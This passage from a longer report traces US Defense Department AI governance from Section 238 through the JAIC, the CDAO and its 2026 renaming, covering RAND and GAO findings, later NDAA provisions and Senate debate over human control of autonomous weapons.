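By 2026 Ernst was arguing for both speed and better rules. On 19 May she chaired the emerging threats subcommittee's hearing on the Pentagon's science budget, where she asked whether the military was using the leading AI companies' models "to the greatest extent possible" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). Emil Michael, who now holds Griffin's old post as research chief, replied in part through his opening statement, in which he said the department had signed agreements with nearly all of those companies to put their technology on its classified networks.

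But Ernst also thought policy was falling behind. The administration wanted to raise the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and other uncrewed systems, from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. The department was also combining autonomous munitions with AI-driven targeting, at a pace that Ernst said its Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate" (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*). That directive, last updated in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not specify how much judgment is appropriate.

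Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* reports that Michael agreed the policy "absolutely needs updating", citing better technology, what adversaries could now do and lessons from fighting Iran. He expected the rules to distinguish between levels of risk and to change more often, which would suit the variety of systems he described, from mine clearing to intercepting hypersonic missiles. The rules could also become looser, since two of his three reasons concern what the military needs in order to fight.

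Reed asked about funding at the same hearing. Michael told him the department was making separate large requests for the autonomous warfare group and for computing power, which he said it needed to build an "AI arsenal".

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who now holds Heinrich's former post as ranking member, made the fullest case for restraint. She does not oppose the AI race with China, which she compared to the nuclear race. She said it mattered who got the most capable AI first and put China 6 to 12 months behind. But she had introduced a bill to keep a human involved in life-and-death decisions, require a human to decide on any nuclear launch, and prevent domestic surveillance with AI. China could do "tomorrow" what the bill would prohibit, she said, and she asked Michael how the United States could keep its values and still win.

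Michael answered that the country had to stay ahead in chips, power, innovation and investment. It also had to stop Chinese developers from "distilling" American models, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. He had warned earlier that such copies lack the original's safeguards and could help with cyber, biological or chemical weapons. This is a reasonable answer about how to keep the lead, but it doesn't address which limits the military should accept while ahead.

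How much Slotkin's limits would slow the military depends on their wording. Requiring a person to authorize a nuclear launch would probably slow it little, because that is already American policy. It would be slowed much more if a person had to approve every drone strike, since a drone that loses its radio link can't receive approval. Slotkin's phrase, "a human being in the conversation", could cover either close control of each strike or a commander's general approval beforehand.

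Slotkin was clearer about who should decide. Private companies now lead AI development, whereas the government paid for and ran the Manhattan Project. She said that a company shouldn't "get to decide what the rules are" and that setting the limits was part of Congress's job.

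## What the Pentagon delivered and how Congress followed up

The Pentagon had produced at least some work on each of Section 238's four main requirements, though its strategy and its definition of AI predated the law.

| Demand | Deadline | What the department did |
|---|---|---|
| Designated official | 13 August 2019 | The JAIC's director was doing part of the job by December 2018 |
| Strategic plan | None | Approved a strategy in June 2018 and published a summary in February 2019 |
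| Study | 13 August 2019 | Commissioned RAND, which published its report in December 2019 |
| Department-wide definition | 13 August 2019 | Had already put a one-sentence definition in the 2018 strategy |

### The official, the strategy and the definition

The JAIC's first director was Jack Shanahan, the general who had run Project Maven. In December 2018, eight months before the secretary had to name the designated official, Shanahan asked the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, for the study that Section 238 assigned to that official. But *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes the work as "in the spirit of" the study that Congress ordered, and never calls Shanahan the designated official. He was probably the first official in practice, but commissioning a study doesn't prove that he was formally designated.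 The evidence is better for the head of the JAIC's successor, whom a December 2021 memo calls the department's "senior official" for AI, data and digital work.

The public summary of the strategy came out on 12 February 2019. Its five aims were to apply AI to key missions, build shared tools and data, train a workforce, work with companies and allies, and lead in military ethics and AI safety. Apart from workforce training, these aims are close to the jobs listed in the JAIC's founding memo. The department had approved the full, classified version two months before Section 238 became law, so it was not a response to Congress's demand for a roadmap and continuous evaluation. It served as the department's AI strategy for five years, until the Pentagon released a new one for data and AI. Demarest (2023) reported the release that November in *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden’s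 executive order*.

The 2018 strategy defines AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence. That is much simpler than the five-part definition in Section 238. The strategy's definition probably did not settle the matter, since RAND's team deliberately avoided committing to a precise definition in 2019.

### RAND's verdict on the JAIC

Tarraf and colleagues first consulted the congressional staff who had drafted the study requirement. They reduced the requirement to three tasks: assess the state of AI relevant to the department, judge how well placed the department was to use it, and recommend improvements.

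RAND's researchers conducted 102 interviews: 59 in the Defense Department, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine in universities. They also wrote six historical case studies and reviewed the department's AI investments, but RAND didn't publish the annex containing that review. They found the department "significantly challenged" in all six areas they rated, which were organization, advancement (research and testing), adoption, innovation, data and talent.

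The harshest finding was that the department had told the JAIC to spread AI throughout the military but had "failed to provide" it with the visibility, authority and resources to do so. According to RAND's key findings, reposted under the name of Tarraf (2019), a lack of longer-term budget commitments might also hinder the center. This fits the JAIC's first budget request, in which the department estimated costs for six years but asked for money for only one.

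The strategy contained no baselines or metrics, so nobody could measure progress toward its goals. The armed services' own AI strategies generally lacked them too.

Tarraf and colleagues also judged that methods for testing AI systems were "nowhere close" to ensuring performance and safety, especially where a failure could hurt people. They expected AI for business systems to spread through the department in the near term, most AI that supports missions in the middle term, and most AI used directly in operations only in the long term.

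RAND's 2019 report, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, made 11 recommendations. The most important was to give whoever was responsible for scaling up AI enough authority and resources to do it. The report offered two ways to do this, one of which would probably need help from Congress. It also recommended that the JAIC write a five-year roadmap with metrics, that the department regularly review its AI spending, and that every funded AI project include a testing budget.

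The JAIC sponsored this research and stood to benefit from the conclusion that it needed more power. I don't think that discredits the finding. Deasy had made much the same point in 2018, when he told Congress that the center wouldn't control the services' projects or money. RAND also criticized the JAIC for lacking a roadmap, not just for lacking authority.

RAND's government interviews for the study ran until 29 August 2019, 16 days after the whole report was due. The report came out that December, and Breaking Defense (2019) expected it to lead to changes in the next defense bills.

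### Education and regular reports: the FY2020 act

The FY2020 NDAA became law on 20 December 2019, too soon for Congress to make much use of RAND's report. Two sections of the act followed up on the JAIC and the department's shortage of AI skills.

Section 256 required the secretary of defense to write a strategy for educating service members in relevant occupations about AI, with a plan for carrying it out. The strategy had to include a curriculum covering, among other things:

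- AI design and software coding;
- how machine learning and neural networks reach decisions;
- military uses of AI and its effect on strategy and doctrine;
- ethical issues, possible biases and weaknesses in the technology.

The strategy and plan were due at the congressional defense committees within 270 days, by 15 September 2020.

The department met this demand with the JAIC's *AI Education Strategy*, dated September 2020, which HSToday lists among the department's main AI documents. The strategy sorts people into six groups by what they do with AI, including leaders who decide how to use it, specialists who build it, and troops who work with the finished product. This division makes sense because a general deciding whether to trust a targeting tool doesn't need to know how to code one.

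Section 260 required a report on the JAIC by 19 March 2020, and then twice a year through 2023. Each report had to describe the center's mission, projects, contracts, staff and partnerships, and how it avoided duplicating other offices' work. It also had to explain the metrics for judging the center's effectiveness; RAND had found that the strategy lacked such metrics. The reports went to the defense committees, and the section didn't require the department to publish them.

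This was the first regular statutory oversight of the JAIC, and it began a year and a half after the center opened. Section 260 defines the JAIC as the center set up under the memo of 27 June 2018, or any successor. This definition traces the center's origin to the memo and does not mention Section 238.

Congress also required the JAIC to inventory the Pentagon's AI projects, and received the first results in April 2021. According to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022), the Navy had 215 projects, the Air Force 80, the Marine Corps 33 and other defense organizations about 125. The Army had the most, so the total was well over 650. Only about 39 of the Navy's projects and eight of those in other organizations had procurement money, which suggests that most were not close to regular use.

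This count was higher than the 592 projects Griffin had counted three years earlier, but it still left out classified projects and those paid for from operations and maintenance accounts, because the department couldn't yet track AI spending in such detail.

### A new boss and new powers: the FY2021 act

Congress used the FY2021 NDAA, which became law on 1 January 2021 over Trump's veto, to address the JAIC's weak position. Section 232 amended Section 238 to have the JAIC's director report to the deputy secretary of defense instead of the CIO. The deputy runs the department day to day and can settle disputes between the services, which the CIO usually can't.

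According to *DOD*, an online summary of the amendment, it put more emphasis on acquiring and developing mature AI. It also gave the secretary more latitude over the JAIC's staff in research, development and procurement. The amendment is probably another reason people later described the center as having been created by Section 238.

Other parts of the same act addressed some of the gaps RAND had found. Section 808 let the JAIC's director directly award up to $75 million in new contracts each year through FY2025. Section 233 created a board of outside advisers.

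The center and its successor don't seem to have used the contracting power much. Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2023), a law firm's guide to the FY2024 NDAA, describes a section ordering the department to submit a plan within 30 days for delegating and using the power, and to demonstrate within 90 days something it had helped deliver. Congress would hardly have asked for this if the two offices had been using the power freely for three years.

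### The CDAO takes over

The JAIC kept its new reporting line for about a year. On 8 December 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of its successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which would report directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service dates the move away from the CIO to this memo, but Congress had ordered that move 11 months earlier.

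Hicks wanted one office for AI, data and digital services because AI tools depend on usable data and on people who can build software. The new office also supervised the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists. The FY2020 NDAA required the department's chief data officer to report through the CIO, so Hicks could only have that official "operationally aligned" with the CDAO.

On 1 February 2022 the department issued two more memos on the CDAO's role. The office would lead strategy and policy for AI and data, remove obstacles to using them, provide shared infrastructure, and "selectively" expand proven tools. This was broader than the JAIC's job, though the word "selectively" suggests the CDAO wouldn't try to run every promising project itself.

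### What the auditors found

Two months after the CDAO opened, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit of the 2018 strategy and its associated plans. The auditors found that these documents had some features of a comprehensive strategy but lacked others, including a full description of the resources needed. The department also had no guidance defining each organization's responsibilities when several worked on AI together, even though coordination was the main purpose of Section 238.

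GAO made seven recommendations on strategy, the project inventory and collaboration. The department's most visible response was its new strategy of November 2023, about 20 months later. Earlier that year, GAO had also reported that many parts of the department were buying or using AI without department-wide guidance on how to acquire it. The department was still planning to write that guidance.

In another audit, covered by MeriTalk, GAO found that the department couldn't say which positions needed AI skills or who belonged to its AI workforce, and hadn't made anyone responsible for finding out. In the 2020 education strategy, the JAIC had described six kinds of people to teach, but the department couldn't reliably identify them.

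Congress turned some of these complaints into legal requirements in the FY2024 NDAA. Section 1544 gave the department 120 days to issue guidance defining what its AI plans should achieve and how to monitor accountability. It also called for an assessment of technical workforce needs. Section 1521 created a governing council for the CDAO to oversee the responsible and ethical use of AI and data. The House had proposed an AI council in 2018, but the conferees dropped it from what became Section 238.

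The department has issued AI ethics policies but hasn't finished carrying them out. Section 238 directed the designated official to help develop ethical policies, and the department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and a plan for applying them, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, in 2022. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that GAO found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 authorized positions as of February. A working council on the subject didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials attributed to other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI.

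GAO recommended fixing the staffing and giving the council a formal charter. These were small requests for a department that was seeking tens of billions of dollars for autonomous systems, so money seems unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

### Back under the research chief

On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the research chief. Feinberg's memo says the aim was to unite AI strategy, development and use, and to deliver capabilities faster, "while preserving statutory responsibilities". The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion".

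Jack Shanahan agreed, arguing that the force concludes an office isn't a priority when it is taken away from the deputy secretary, whatever the intent. Supporters replied that the CDAO would be better placed to turn AI research into equipment under the research chief, who controls the laboratories and engineering organizations that do this work.

Both arguments have merit. The research chief can help with technology, but many of the CDAO's problems involve data, staff and purchasing in parts of the department that the research chief doesn't run. RAND's main complaint in 2019 was that the central AI office lacked the authority for a department-wide job, and a lower place in the hierarchy doesn't help with that.

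The move also raises the legal question of whether Section 238 already determines who the CDAO reports to, because Congress put the JAIC under the deputy secretary in 2021. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could set a reporting line for the CDAO, as it did for the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Its analyst therefore probably does not think that Section 238 already sets one.

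In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further by grouping the CDAO with DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and other bodies under Emil Michael, the research chief. The Department of War (the Defense Department's secondary name) describes the reorganization in *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*. The change put the research chief in charge of AI after all, as the Senate's drafters had probably expected. Cameron Stanley became head of the CDAO.

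The same month, the department released an AI Acceleration Strategy, which GovCIO Media describes as part of an effort to become an "AI-first organization" and use more commercial technology. According to Air University, Hegseth gave the CDAO 30 days to define "deployment velocity metrics" for the strategy's leading projects and told it to report on them at least monthly. RAND had criticized the 2018 strategy for having no metrics. The new ones measure how fast tools reach users, which doesn't show whether the tools work well.

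In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language, and on 13 November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), existing programs and partnerships will continue. They include the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that grew out of Project Maven. The announcement gave no new reporting line, so the office probably still reports to Michael.

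Section 238 was meant to make one identifiable person responsible for AI. The department still has such a person, but the public can no longer see who is responsible for the main programs under them. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now names only Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Pentagon spokespersons wouldn't say who was running the Maven program.

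### The law in late 2026

Vincent also points out that the new terminology doesn't change existing rules on AI unless Congress passes legislation. Section 238 remains in force, as amended, and still refers to "artificial intelligence". The heading that originally listed nine duties now lists 11.

Congress has kept adding to the mandate in other sections. The FY2026 NDAA, signed in December 2025, ordered a committee of senior leaders to prepare for AI more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). It also ordered a team led by the CDAO to develop common ways to assess AI models.

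The FY2027 bill could change Section 238. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee. In June, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, filed an amendment that would rewrite the section around the CDAO. Filing an amendment only asks the House to consider it, so the text is better evidence of what some members want than of what the law will become.

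Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields. The amendment would require the CDAO to run wargames on AGI crises, plan the government's response to them, and protect the most capable models from theft. The CDAO would also study whether the department should build AGI itself in a secure central project. Generals and admirals would learn about "safety, alignment, and control challenges", which the Armed Services leaders of 2018 hardly discussed.

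Harrigan's text would also require measurable benchmarks for every duty in Section 238. The secretary would have to tell Congress within 180 days how well the CDAO had carried out those duties and where it had fallen short.
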